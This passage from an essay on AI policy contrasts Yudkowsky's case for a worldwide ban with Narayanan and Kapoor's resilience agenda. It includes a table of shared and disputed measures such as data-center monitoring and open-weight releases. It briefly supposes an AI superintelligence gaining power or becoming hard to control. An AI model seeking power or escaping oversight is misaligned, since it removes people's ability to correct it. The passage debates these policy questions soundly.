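If advocates never put organized pressure on companies to keep AI isolated, the end of isolation cannot show that such pressure would have failed. This weakens the argument that companies will refuse any precaution, but does not show that a campaign would have worked. Campaigners might have embarrassed OpenAI into delaying its plugins, but they would have had more trouble stopping thousands of customers from writing scaffolds.

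This view assumes that companies or legislators will give way to public pressure even over a popular product. No leading developer heeded the 2023 letter, which is evidence against that assumption. The European campaign against genetically modified crops supports it, though shoppers there had an easy alternative. A large campaign for a narrow limit, such as keeping agents out of bank accounts, would be a better test. If both companies and legislators ignored that campaign, there would be little reason to think one could have kept AI isolated.

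### The premise that divides them

Yudkowsky and Narayanan disagree more about what developers will eventually build than about why isolation ended. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation seems an appealing approach, "possibly even a necessary one." Yudkowsky thinks ordinary defenses would be useless against such a system, and that nobody could stay safe by "hiding in the woods."

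The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will learn to do everything people can do, but better. This is nearly right but omits a second disagreement, since someone could expect AI to outperform people at every task and still believe that institutions can keep it from gaining power. The title of Narayanan's October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), refers to this distinction.

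The two strategies still have much in common. The table compares the resilience agenda with the proposals of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| Measure | Supporters of a worldwide ban | Supporters of resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting whistleblowers | For, to expose secret projects | For |
| Making developers disclose what their models can do | For, to prepare for a halt | For |
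| Screening DNA orders | No conflict, but no defense against superintelligence | For |
| Monitoring large data centers | Essential | Doubtful, as training gets cheaper |
| Publishing capable open-weight models | Against | Cautiously for |
| Halting frontier training worldwide | Essential | Against |

People who think the danger was overstated could support the first three measures too, since these also protect against ordinary crime and negligence. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "no regret" for policies that help no matter what happens with AI, and they hope that people with very different beliefs can agree on them.

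Open-weight models are the hardest point to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor favor releasing them because defenders need good tools and because everyone's dependence on a few companies is risky. They admit that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But by then a government could stop only future releases, since it could not recall the models already released.
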